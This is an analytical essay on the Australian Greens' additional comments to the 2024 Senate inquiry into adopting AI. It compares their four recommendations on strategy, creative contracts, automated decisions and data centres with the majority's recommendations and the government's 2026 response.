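# The Australian Greens' additional comments on the 2024 Senate inquiry into adopting AI

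## The inquiry, its thirteen recommendations and the responses attached to them

In November 2024 Senator David Shoebridge of the Australian Greens attached a statement of about two pages to the final report of a Senate inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI). The committee had made thirteen recommendations to the government, the main one being a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. Shoebridge, the committee's deputy chair, did not oppose them but added four more, on a national AI strategy, contracts in the creative industries, automated decisions and the environmental impact of data centres. Two senators from the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties then in opposition, attached a dissent.

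The Senate, the upper house of Australia's federal parliament, created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. It asked the committee to study the opportunities and effects of AI uptake in Australia under seven headings, including bias and error, overseas regulation, threats to democracy and environmental impacts. A select committee is created for one inquiry and dissolves after it presents its final report, according to the Australian Senate's *Committees*, a chapter of its practice manual. The Australian Senate's *Introduction and background* (2024), the opening chapter of the committee's final report, describes a period of heightened public interest that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

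The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024. On 17 September, the Senate extended its deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that it could consider any effect of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) on the United States election of 5 November. On 10 October, the committee tabled an interim report on AI and elections with five recommendations. The Greens also attached comments to that report, called the October comments here to distinguish them from the November comments on the final report. The committee found few reports of deepfakes in the American election and no significant effect on its course or outcome.

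Six senators sat on the committee at the end. Tony Sheldon of Labor, the governing party, chaired it. Lisa Darmanin held the second Labor seat from 4 July, when Fatima Payman left the committee. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds sat for the Coalition, and David Pocock sat as an independent from the Australian Capital Territory. The member list in the Australian Senate's printed report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), mistakenly puts Reynolds under Labor. Labor had no majority of its own and both Coalition senators dissented, so the majority behind the thirteen recommendations consisted of Labor, the Greens and Pocock.

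### Majority reports, additional comments and dissents

The majority report is the text that most of a committee's members agree to. Senate standing order 38(2) gives members the right to attach their own views. They use a dissenting report to disagree with the majority report or some of its recommendations, and additional comments to add to it without opposing it, usually because they think it left something out or didn't go far enough.

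Additional comments therefore imply some agreement, but how much depends on their wording. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) supported all of the chair's recommendations. The Australian Greens expressly endorsed only those on automated decisions, and called the lack of an overarching strategy "a little disappointing". Shoebridge's agreement with the rest is inferred from his decision not to dissent. This is weaker evidence than an explicit endorsement, but the inference is fair because he could have dissented, as two of his colleagues did.

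Members also need not show their colleagues what they plan to attach before the report is printed. The Senate reaffirmed this in a resolution in the Australian Senate's *Committees*, a set of procedural orders with the same title as the manual's chapter. The majority report therefore cannot be expected to answer the Greens' four requests, and the lack of an answer is not evidence that the Labor senators considered and rejected them.

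Neither the whole committee's recommendations nor those attached by a single senator legally bind the government, but a single senator's recommendations lack the political weight of a majority. A committee reports its findings to the Senate, and ministers decide what to do about them. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report.

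### The guardrails paper and Option 3

By the time the committee recommended a new law, the government had already sought comment on three models for one. It had been consulting on AI rules since mid-2023, and in an interim response in January 2024 it concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms. It gave the details in September 2024 in a proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Comment was open from 5 September to 4 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a law-firm briefing by Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024).

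The department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which would place legal duties on those who develop high-risk AI and on the organisations that deploy it. The duties cover testing before and during use, transparency towards users, authorities and other firms in the supply chain, and accountability for managing risk. Guardrail 5, for example, deals with human oversight, and guardrail 7 with procedures for challenging an outcome. The department wanted to act before people come into contact with a system, and to leave alone low-risk uses such as parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic flow. It argued for mandatory rules because most submitters to the earlier consultation no longer thought voluntary compliance with Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight non-binding principles from 2019, was enough in high-risk settings.

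It then set out three ways to give the guardrails legal force. Under Option 1, parliament would write them into existing regulatory frameworks, field by field. Under Option 2, it would pass a framework law and amend existing legislation to match. Under Option 3, it would pass one new AI Act for the whole economy. If a firm sold the same CV-screening tool to hospitals, banks and shops, a single act would set its duties under Option 3, but under Option 1 they could vary with each buyer's industry and with which statutes parliament had amended so far.

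The Australian Senate committee rejected Option 1, adapting existing frameworks. It argued in its second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, that this would leave regulation siloed and inconsistent. It saw merit in both of the other options but preferred Option 3, a new AI Act, because reforming one area of law at a time could let some rights "fall through the cracks" and would require parliament to keep updating many separate statutes as the technology changed. An AI Act would still allow targeted amendments to other laws, such as workplace law. The committee conceded that a new act might duplicate existing duties, but judged that the benefits outweighed this.

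Those who gave evidence disagreed about whether Australia needed a standalone AI law. The Human Rights Law Centre and the Regional Universities Network favoured something like the European Union's AI Act, which commenced on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to risk. The broadcaster SBS doubted that a standalone law was needed, and the digital industry group DIGI wanted the government to look first at clarifying and strengthening existing rules. The committee noted that much of this resistance came from companies that would have to comply, but Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay also wanted to adapt existing laws where possible and write new ones for the gaps.

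The committee argued that an AI Act would fit the "approaches or intended approaches" of the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. This comparison offers less support than it first appears to, because some of those approaches were only intended. By the committee's own account, Canada's bill was still before parliament, and the British government had only announced that it meant to introduce one. The local evidence was also limited, because five of the six hearings took place before the proposals paper came out. Most witnesses could therefore discuss a standalone law in general, but not Option 3 as the department had framed it.

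### Deciding what is high-risk

High-risk AI means uses of AI that are likely enough to cause serious harm that special legal duties should apply to them. The law can define these uses in two basic ways, with a list or with principles. A list lets firms check whether their use is covered, but it omits uses that nobody anticipated. Principles provide tests that can cover new uses, though firms may be left unsure whether the law applies to them. The department's proposed principles covered, among other things, harm to a person's rights, to physical or mental health, to groups of people, and to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law. The assessment would also account for the severity and likelihood of the harm.

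The Australian Senate's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* describes a disagreement over payroll that shows how much judgment it takes to apply the department's principles for identifying high-risk AI. Under those principles, a CV-scanning service that determines whether someone suits a job could be high-risk, while a system that pre-fills payroll information from attendance data probably would not be. The committee found the second answer concerning because a payroll error can severely damage a worker's rights and economic security. A list of high-risk uses could settle the question, but only if it included payroll.

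The committee chose to combine principles with a non-exhaustive list of examples. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia had both supported that design in the department's consultation.

### The thirteen recommendations

The thirteen recommendations in the Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) fall into six groups. The first group covers the proposed AI Act. The committee recommended a law in line with Option 3 (recommendation 1), the mixed definition (recommendation 2), and the inclusion of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in the list of high-risk uses (recommendation 3). The last is an odd entry in a list of uses, since it makes a model high-risk however it is used.

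Some of the committee's reasons for recommendation 3 concerned the models, in particular the breadth and scale of their possible applications. Others concerned the companies: their market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material, and their evasiveness at the inquiry. The committee gave Google a list of 28 of its products and services and asked which had supplied user data for AI training. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data, and referred the senators to its privacy policy. Meta did not answer whether it had used private messages from WhatsApp and Messenger. These concerns about the companies are good grounds for a duty to disclose, but weaker grounds for classifying every general-purpose model as high-risk. The committee answered the complaint that compliance would be burdensome by saying that firms with the resources to develop such models have the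 resources to comply, which is more convincing for Google than for a small developer.

Recommendation 4 deals with "sovereign AI capability", roughly Australia's ability to build AI, or at least to control how it uses foreign AI. The committee wanted more government support for this capability in areas where Australia already has an advantage, and for unique First Nations perspectives. It did not want a government-backed general-purpose model, in large part because of the cost. The Australian Senate's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* cites estimates from CSIRO, the national science agency, that a computing cluster on the scale of those behind recent ChatGPT models would cost close to A$1 billion, while adapting an existing model to Australian data would cost about A$100 million. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, had argued that building a model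 was worthwhile mainly for the infrastructure it would leave behind, but even he wanted public money to support private developers.

Recommendations 5 to 7 are about work. The committee asked that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include any use that affects people's rights at work, and that the government apply existing work health and safety law to the risks of AI. That law already requires employers to identify and minimise risks and to consult their workforce, and it lets workers stop work when they face serious and imminent danger. In recommendation 7, the committee asked only for thorough consultation on further rules. It said it had run short of time on questions such as job losses and algorithmic management, which a House of Representatives committee was then examining.

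The committee's tone is much angrier on creative work (recommendations 8 to 10). It wrote of the "unprecedented theft" of creators' work by multinational technology companies, although elsewhere it accepted that the practice might not already be unlawful and said that, if so, "it should be". Recommendation 9, the firmest of the three, is that the government require AI developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training data, and to license and pay for them. Recommendations 8 and 10 call for consultation, the first through the Attorney-General's Department's reference group on copyright and AI, and the second on how to pay creators when commercial AI outputs draw on their work.

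Recommendations 11 and 12 concern automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes a decision about a person wholly or largely without a human decision-maker. The committee defined the term more broadly, to include systems that only recommend a decision or guide the official who makes it. Both recommendations draw on two earlier inquiries. Proposal 19.3 of a review of the Privacy Act would give people a right to request meaningful information about how substantially automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect are made. The royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients, called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor automated decisions.

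The committee acknowledged in the Australian Senate's *Automated decision-making* that the government had already accepted all of this in principle. The committee added pressure to carry it out. There was some need for this, as the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that it had not yet done a comprehensive audit of where federal agencies used automated decision-making.

The last recommendation, on AI infrastructure, is the vaguest. In the Australian Senate's *Impacts of AI on the environment*, the committee reported that data centres might account for around 5 per cent of Australia's energy use, with some projections as high as 15 per cent by 2030, and that they use very large amounts of water. It stressed that the estimates were uncertain and the industry lacked consistent standards for measuring and reporting its impacts. Yet it considered existing climate policy strong enough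 to handle the emissions, so long as energy planning allowed for AI's needs, and it left land use to existing environmental and planning law. Recommendation 13 therefore asks for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to the growth of AI infrastructure, without proposing a reporting standard or naming anyone to apply it.

Like the Greens, Pocock asked for more, because he thought some of the recommendations needed to go "further, faster". He wanted legislation for the mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period, a ban on AI in electoral material before the next federal election, and funding for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He also asked for an urgent bill to strengthen copyright law and clarify how it applies to generative AI, along with money for a copyright register and for enforcement.

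## The four recommendations in the Greens' comments

The Australian Government responded to the recommendations from the committee, the Greens and Pocock in a single document, but did not answer them one by one. It grouped all the inquiry's recommendations into seven themes and listed the relevant ones at the top of each part. All four of the Greens' recommendations appear in those lists. The government neither accepted nor rejected any of the four, so readers can find its position only by comparing each recommendation with the text below the list.

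### A national AI strategy

The Greens asked the government to begin consultation on a National Strategy on AI. The strategy would "develop sovereign capacity for human-centric AI in Australia" and cover innovation and investment, the move to an AI-enabled economy and workforce, and the "prioritisation of environmental goals". The Greens asked for this because the majority had proposed no overarching strategy to bring Australian regulation into line with the United Kingdom, Europe, California or other jurisdictions. The closest majority recommendation, number 4, covers support for sovereign AI capability but does not mention jobs or the environment.

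The Australian Greens defined neither "sovereign capacity" nor "human-centric". The first presumably means much the same as the majority's "sovereign AI capability". The second is vaguer, and the closest official wording is the first of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which is that AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment. Most developers would claim that their systems do this, so the term excludes very little without a test, and the Greens offered a test only for automated decisions.

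"Sovereign" is hard to apply too. Suppose a Brisbane hospital sorts emergency patients with an American company's model that runs in a Sydney data centre. The patient data stays in Australia, but the American company can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. The tool is sovereign only if the word refers to location rather than control. The government has since chosen a broad meaning that would probably cover the hospital's tool. In *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sovereign capability includes developing AI in Australia, partnering with leading firms that build frontier models, and adopting AI across sectors.

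The National AI Plan, which the government released on 2 December 2025, is the obvious candidate for the strategy. It has three goals (capture the opportunity, spread the benefits, keep Australians safe) and nine areas of work, including domestic capability, investment, worker training and public services. The plan covers most of the Greens' list, but the environment is not one of the nine areas. The government presents sustainability as a condition on the growth of data centres, not a priority in its own right.

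Australia has a national AI strategy in the ordinary sense, but the Plan does little to bring the country's regulation closer to that of other jurisdictions, which was the Greens' reason for wanting a strategy. The government wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It listed the strategy request under infrastructure, AI capability and support for workers, but not under safety and regulation.

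### Contracts for voices and other creative work

Second, the Greens asked for "regulatory guidance" to stop companies from using contracts in the creative industries "unfairly and inappropriately" to acquire a person's likeness, personal attributes or creative works for machine learning or other AI uses. Shoebridge wrote that the majority had dealt with copyright and transparency but missed this problem. Many witnesses had described companies reinterpreting old contracts, often from before generative AI existed, as permission to train models on someone's work or copy their voice.

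The Canberra Times' *Australia's AI laws are decades out of date* reported the clearest example, from the voice actor Cooper Mortlock. He expected to record 52 episodes of an animated series, but the producer cancelled it at about episode 30. A year later, he told the inquiry, the company released another episode with what was obviously an AI copy of his voice and those of the other actors. It first denied using AI, then said his contract allowed it. Mortlock said he could not have foreseen this when he signed, because voice cloning was not as good or as common then. This is Mortlock's side of a dispute, but the Australian Association of Voice Actors described the same practice among other clients, according to In the Cove's *Why A Lane Cove Local Is Pushing For AI Regulation In Canberra*.

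Information Age's *AI is direct threat to Australian creatives, industry says* reported that the association also told senators about "strong arm tactics" to make actors sign new contracts that permit cloning. The Greens gave only old contracts as their reason, but their request is worded broadly enough to cover new ones too.

The majority's copyright recommendations would not have helped Mortlock much. The Senate committee discussed voice cloning mainly as something companies do without consent, and expressed moral concern about it, but its recommendations on creative work were about copyright, consultation and payment. Recommendation 9 would require AI developers to license the copyrighted works they use. But copyright protects a recording, not the sound of a voice, and the producer often owns the recording and can say it already holds the licence. The actor's concern is whether she ever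 agreed to sell a synthetic version of herself.

Suppose she signed a contract in 2019 that let the producer use her recordings in all media "now known or later devised". Existing law gives her a few arguments:

- **Interpretation.** Australian courts ask what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood the words to mean at the time. In 2019 that person would probably have thought of new ways to distribute her performance, not of new performances by a machine. But the clause is broad, and she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.
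- **Unfair contract terms.** Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can strike out a term that creates a significant imbalance, would cause detriment and goes beyond what the stronger party reasonably needs to protect its interests. This applies only to standard-form contracts with consumers or small businesses. A freelance actor may count as a small business, but an employee does not.
- **Reputation.** Actors may be able to sue under consumer law or for passing off (trading on someone else's reputation), but only if they have a reputation in the sound of their voice, according to MinterEllison's *The human voice, Gen-AI and Australian law*. The law firm noted that nobody had yet tested this in Australia. It would suit a famous singer better than an actor whom audiences hear but cannot name.

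Parliament has strengthened the law on unfair terms, but mostly too late to help her. Courts can impose penalties for unfair terms only in contracts made, renewed or varied from November 2023. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, can set aside unfair terms for some independent contractors, but only in contracts from 26 August 2024 onwards.

Guidance could still help, for example by clarifying for producers that a general media clause does not cover cloning, but it could not change a contract from 2019 or bind a court interpreting it. Actors have also tried to fix the problem themselves. The Australian Association of Voice Actors' *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025) is a model contract that bars a client from generating a soundalike or passing recordings to third parties, and it overrides conflicting terms. An actor can use it to fix an old contract, but only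 if the client signs.

The government listed the request under support for workers and under copyright, but did not mention creative contracts, likeness or voice cloning in either part. It confirmed that it was not considering a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy works for training without permission. It also reported consultations on licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. These measures could help copyright owners, but they do not settle what an actor agreed to in a 2019 contract.

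The government promised to consider AI in its consultations on the next National Cultural Policy. The Australian Association of Voice Actors responded with *Generative-AI & the Australian Arts* (2026), which asked for an explicit copyright framework and for compensation for people whose work AI developers had already scraped.

### Automated decisions and the "better off" test

The Greens supported the majority's recommendations on automated decision-making, but also recommended that the government ensure automated systems make decisions without human intervention only where the people subject to the decision "are better off". Shoebridge argued that Robodebt had damaged public trust, so the government should assure people that automation would be both transparent and in their interest.

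Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If a person did not explain a mismatch, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed unemployment payments would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly reported no income. The system would then raise a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

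The Greens' rule is easiest to apply to a grant. If a system automatically pays A$1,000 to every household in a flood zone, the recipients are better off and get the money sooner. The same system may wrongly refuse a family just outside the boundary. A simple remedy is to let the system approve claims but send every refusal to an officer.

The rule is harder to apply to a debt notice, because the Greens did not say what the person's outcome should be compared with. Almost nobody is better off receiving a notice than not receiving one, even if they owe the money. On that reading, the rule bans all fully automatic debt notices and would have stopped Robodebt's. If the comparison is instead with the same notice sent by an officer, an accurate automatic notice might be allowed, since it could arrive before the debt grew. The stricter reading fits the Greens' reasons better, but it would require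 an officer to handle every small, undisputed debt.

The rule works worst when places are scarce. Suppose a system ranks 300 families applying for 100 subsidised childcare places. The ranking leaves 100 families better off and 200 without a place. Sending only the refusals to an officer no longer helps, because each automatic approval uses up a place that another family wanted. The government would have to keep an officer in charge of the whole ranking, or judge the benefit across all the applicants, which is not quite what the Greens wrote.

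"Human intervention" needs a definition too. An officer who approves 500 notices a day on a system's advice has intervened in some sense. The Department of Health warned the inquiry about "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on decision-support systems. Involving an officer would also not have made Robodebt lawful, because income averaging was not adequate proof of a debt, whether a person or a computer did the calculation.

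The Greens tried to settle which decisions government should automate, a question the majority left open. The committee had heard that the law should be clearer on this, but its recommendations concentrated on explanation, consistency and monitoring. Within its narrow field, interim guidance from 2023 was already stricter than the Greens' proposal. It instructed federal public servants not to let generative AI tools make the final decision on government services, whether or not the decision favoured the applicant.

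A narrower legal change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what kinds of personal information they use, where the decisions affect people's rights or interests. A welfare recipient could learn from this that an agency automates debt notices, but not why it sent one to her. The change also does not stop agencies from automating decisions that make people worse off. The majority wanted people to have a right to ask for an explanation of how such decisions are made. The government is still considering this as part of its work on automation in government services, so it is unclear whether the right would also cover banks and insurers.

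The Attorney-General's Department is also developing a legal framework for automated government services. The royal commission wanted such a framework to include a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and independent expert access to the algorithms. These safeguards would have helped people discover and challenge Robodebt's averaging. They regulate how an agency decides, whereas the Greens wanted to limit automation according to its effect on the person. The government came closest to the Greens' idea when it wrote that automation should "benefit the Australian community". This test differs from the Greens' because recovering a genuine debt benefits taxpayers but not the debtor.

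### Data centres, energy and water

The Greens' last and most detailed recommendation was for a "comprehensive roadmap" on AI's environmental impacts, with new building standards for data centres, incentives to use renewable energy, more efficient code, water recycling, and plans to reuse and recycle hardware. The roadmap should also include reporting on impacts over a data centre's whole life, and benchmarks for energy and water use. Shoebridge argued that current building standards did not suit AI, and that the rules for development applications did not account for a centre's future operating impacts. In recommendation 13, the majority had asked only for a coordinated approach to growth.

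The committee had collected plenty of evidence that the growth of data centres could strain electricity and water supplies. An official told it that data centres used about 13 to 14 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2020 and were projected to use 40 to 50 per cent by 2030. The energy researcher Dylan McConnell testified that Australian grid planning had not allowed for such extreme growth. In West Des Moines, Iowa, a data centre serving OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 6 per cent of the district's water at peak times in summer.

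The estimates for single queries are less useful because they describe models that are now several years old and because they vary widely. One witness cited estimates that a ChatGPT text query used between ten and 90 times as much energy as a simple Google search. The committee also wrongly described an Australian estimate of 500 millilitres of water for 26 queries as roughly four times higher than a European estimate of one tablespoon per query. The Australian estimate works out to about 19 millilitres per query, which is also roughly one tablespoon.

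Much of the Greens' list clearly comes from evidence given to the inquiry. The AI researcher Kate Crawford proposed benchmarks for energy and water, incentives for renewables and mandatory environmental reporting. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Western Australia recommended efficient code, and described cooling its computers with water from an aquifer and then returning it. Reporting is probably the most useful item, because the committee found that companies treated much of the relevant data as commercially sensitive.

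Efficient code is the weakest of the proposed measures, because a company that halves the energy per query and then serves four times as many queries uses twice as much energy. The committee similarly expected efficiency gains to bring "merely slower rates of growth". An energy benchmark would need to account for total use to avoid this. Benchmarks can also conflict, since a data centre may save water by switching to a cooling system that needs more electricity. The Greens did not say whether saving water or electricity should come first in a dry region with a coal-heavy grid.

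In its April 2026 reply, the government acknowledged that data centres use substantial energy and can use a lot of water. It pointed to work by federal and state ministers, and said it was developing voluntary principles with the states and exploring coordinated approvals for projects that followed the principles. It did not take up building standards, life-cycle reporting or benchmarks.

The Greens then pursued the issue in the Senate, which set up an inquiry into AI data centres on 13 May. Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who became its chair, argued in the Australian Greens' *Greens secure parliamentary inquiry into AI data centres* (2026) that communities needed proper scrutiny of the industry's demand for energy and water. On 24 June, in the Australian Greens' *Greens call for a moratorium* (2026), she went much further than the November comments and called for a halt to building and approving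 new data centres "until we get the regulations right". She wanted rules on energy and water, and protections for artists, but did not say which rules would be enough to end the pause.

The government moved towards binding rules in July, but without a moratorium. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards on site selection, electricity, water and effects on the grid, which would replace non-binding "Expectations" from earlier in the year, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres*. *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also wanted data centres to put more power into the grid than they took out. This went further than the incentives the Greens requested in 2024. But the legislation was not due until 2027, and Greenpeace joined the call for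 a moratorium in the meantime, according to Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026).

The states are an obstacle because they control much of planning and environmental approval. *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Queensland refused to support the energy standards and that by late August the federal government planned to legislate anyway, which raised constitutional questions. The power source was also in dispute. In an opinion piece that month, *Australia's backdown on data centres*, Noroozenijad (2026) argued that the government had retreated and would let data centres use coal and gas.

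The September consultation paper is the most recent federal version of the standards. Under PM&C's proposals, large data centres would have to contribute to the energy transition, minimise water use, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, consult local people and support training. The proposals overlap with the Greens' roadmap on energy and water, but the paper's main headings do not include hardware recycling, efficient code or life-cycle reporting.

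Parliamentary inquiries have since disagreed about data centres. In November, a New South Wales inquiry called for a moratorium on new AI data centre approvals (Smith 2026, *Inquiry calls for moratorium on new AI data centre approvals*). The federal parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence supported more data centres, with national standards for their effects on energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

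## Whether the Greens asked for stronger and more enforceable rules than the majority

In November 2024 the Greens wanted the government to look at more uses of AI than the majority did, but asked for fewer binding laws. Weeks earlier they had proposed a firm ban on election deepfakes, and from 2025 they campaigned for an AI regulator.

### The objection to a focus on high-risk AI

In paragraph 1.3 of the November comments, the Australian Greens regretted the lack of a strategy to align regulation with the UK, Europe and California. They also argued that the committee's focus on high-risk AI had left "many of the more mainstream uses" without adequate consideration. They thought these uses were often positive but never free of risk.

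The foreign comparison was weak at the time. The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires some disclosure from providers of chatbots and makers of deepfakes, and barely regulates most other uses. Copying it would have kept the emphasis on high-risk AI that the Greens criticised. The majority's proposal for an Australian AI Act was also the recommendation most likely to bring Australia closer to Europe.

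The UK was a reasonable example of a country with a national AI strategy, having published one in 2021. But the Greens wanted a strategy to align regulation, and in November 2024 the UK had no general AI statute and mostly left AI to its existing regulators.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a major bill on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was close to the opposite of the Greens' complaint. He said the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

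California had enacted narrower AI laws that month, including AB 2602. Under that law, a contract term that lets a digital replica replace a performer's work is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. Such a law would have suited the Greens, who wanted to stop unfair contracts of this kind, but they asked only for guidance.

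California fits the comparison better now. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though it does not cover mainstream uses either. The UK still has no general AI statute. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's duties for high-risk AI until standards and other support were ready.

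The complaint about mainstream uses is stronger than the foreign comparison. Suppose a shoe shop's website has a chatbot that answers questions about sizes and refunds. Under the EU's act, customers must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. In the Australian proposals, telling people about AI was one of the guardrails, which would apply only to high-risk AI, and the shop's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. It might under Recommendation 3, because it probably runs on a large language model, which the majority wanted to treat as high-risk however it was used. Even then, the duties might fall on the model's developer and not on the shop. The Greens had found a real gap, but they did not propose the obvious remedy, a light disclosure duty for everyday AI.

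### Duties, regulators and penalties

A rule is enforceable if it creates a legal duty, names a body that can apply it and sets a consequence for breaking it. A committee recommendation cannot do this by itself, so it is fair to judge each one by the kind of rule it would produce if the government adopted it as written.

| Recommendation | Legal duty | Body to apply it | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
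| Majority: AI Act | Yes, the guardrails for high-risk AI | Not named | Not stated |
| Greens 1: national AI strategy | None | None | None |
| Greens 2: creative contracts | None, only guidance | Not named | None |
| Greens 3: automated decisions | Possibly, a limit on full automation | Not named | Not stated |
| Greens 4: data centres | Possibly, through new building standards | Not named | Not stated |

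The committee majority did not name a regulator or a penalty in recommendation 1 either, but it asked for legislation, and parliament could write both into a new act. Some of its other recommendations could use existing enforcement. For example, the majority wanted work health and safety law, which already has inspectors and penalties, to apply to AI.

Two of the Greens' recommendations could have become enforceable through other measures. The Greens supported the majority's call for a body to monitor automated decisions in government, and that body could have checked whether people were "better off". New building standards for data centres could have gone into the National Construction Code, which the states and territories apply through their own building laws. A data centre that failed the standards might then not get approval. The Greens suggested neither use, and they did not say whether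 environmental reporting should be compulsory.

A defender of the Greens could reply that they did not need to repeat the case for an AI Act, because they had not opposed it and senators use additional comments to fill gaps. On this reading, the majority's thirteen recommendations should be compared with those thirteen plus the Greens' four, so the Greens clearly asked for more.

This is a good answer to anyone who reads the comments as a weak alternative to the AI Act. But the four additions are still not binding, and an act for high-risk AI would have missed many of the mainstream uses that worried the Greens. The Greens could also have used their comments to push for faster or tougher legislation, as Pocock did in his when he asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period.

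### The October proposal to ban election deepfakes

The Greens had been much firmer in October. The committee's interim report recommended voluntary codes on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content before the next federal election. It also recommended a thorough review of further options, including mandatory codes and a ban on political deepfakes during election periods, according to *Fakes* (2024), a law blog post that reprints the recommendations. The Australian Greens said it was disappointing that none of this would deal with the problem in time. They had proposed amendments to the report for a temporary ban, but the committee did not adopt them.

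The ban would have started when the election writs (the formal orders to hold an election) were issued and ended the day after the vote. For the 3 May 2025 election, it would have run from 31 March to 4 May, about five weeks. It would have covered "unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates", with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings. The law would have expired when the new parliament began. Shoebridge accepted that it would be hard to pass a law so quickly, but argued that the risk justified the haste.

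Australian electoral advertising has to carry an authorisation, a short statement of who is responsible for it. Shoebridge complained that a deepfake of the prime minister would be legal as long as it was "properly authorised under the Electoral Act". In the next paragraph he proposed a ban on unauthorised videos. If he was using the word in the same sense, the proposal had a serious problem, because it would still have allowed an authorised deepfake of the prime minister.

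The Greens did not say whether "unauthorised" meant without an electoral authorisation statement or without the consent of the person shown, and a bill would have had to define it. Suppose a party publishes an AI video in which the prime minister appears to promise to abolish Medicare, and puts its own authorisation at the end. The video would be legal under the first meaning but banned under the second. The second is more sensible, because electoral law already required authorisations on political advertising and a ban based on them would have added little. It would also let a candidate use an AI video of herself, perhaps to speak to voters in another language.

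The ban would also have covered videos but not audio, even though robocalls to New Hampshire voters had used a cloned voice of President Biden in January 2024. It would have protected only candidates, and the Greens did not say whether it would bind the person who made a video, the party that shared it or the platform that hosted it. They named no enforcement body or penalty, though an amendment to the Electoral Act could have relied on the electoral commission and the courts. Despite these gaps, the proposal was a prohibition with dates and exceptions, which made it more precise than any of the November recommendations.

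The Australian Government introduced its own bill in 2024 to prohibit misleading electoral communications and require labels on digitally altered material, but parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election. In its April 2026 response, the government reported that its election integrity taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with the running of the election and probably did not affect trust in the results. This finding weakens the case for acting quickly, but it covers the election as a whole, and a deepfake can mislead voters about one candidate without disrupting an election.

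### The Greens' later calls for a regulator

For the 2025 election, the Greens proposed an Independent Regulator of Digital Rights. It would require "Digital Rights Impact Assessments" for AI that can harm the public, get more access to data held by large technology companies, and establish who is accountable when AI causes harm. This proposal came much closer to being enforceable because it included required assessments, a regulator and, judging by the costing, fines.

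The policy would also have reached beyond high-risk AI. Almost any system can harm the public, including a shoe shop's chatbot if it gives customers wrong advice about refunds. The policy therefore covered the mainstream uses the Greens had raised in November, but without a threshold the regulator could have spent much of its time on trivial assessments.

The Parliamentary Budget Office costed the regulator in *Independent Regulator of Digital Rights* (2025). The regulator would start on 1 July 2026 and grow over three years to 140 staff and a budget of A$50 million a year, for a total of A$115.1 million to 2028–29. These figures are based on the size of eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, not on an estimate of how many AI systems would need assessment. The office did not judge whether the money would be enough, and it could not estimate income from fines because it could not predict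 how often organisations would break the rules. Funding would not rise with inflation, so growing staff costs would gradually leave less for everything else.

The Australian Greens' policy for workplaces was tougher still. Their *Digital Rights* proposed an AI Workplace Change Division inside the national workplace tribunal, with power to review and amend "high-impact" proposals. For example, the division could change a supermarket chain's plan to use AI to set the pace of warehouse work. The majority had asked only for consultation on new workplace rules. The Greens did not define "high-impact", so it is unclear how many employers would have had to submit their plans.

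In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). Shoebridge responded in the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025) by calling for a standalone AI Act and an AI Safety Commission to manage and regulate emerging risks. He also repeated the doubtful claim that Europe, Canada and the UK were building "proper AI laws". Canada's bill had lapsed in January, and the British government had not introduced a bill.

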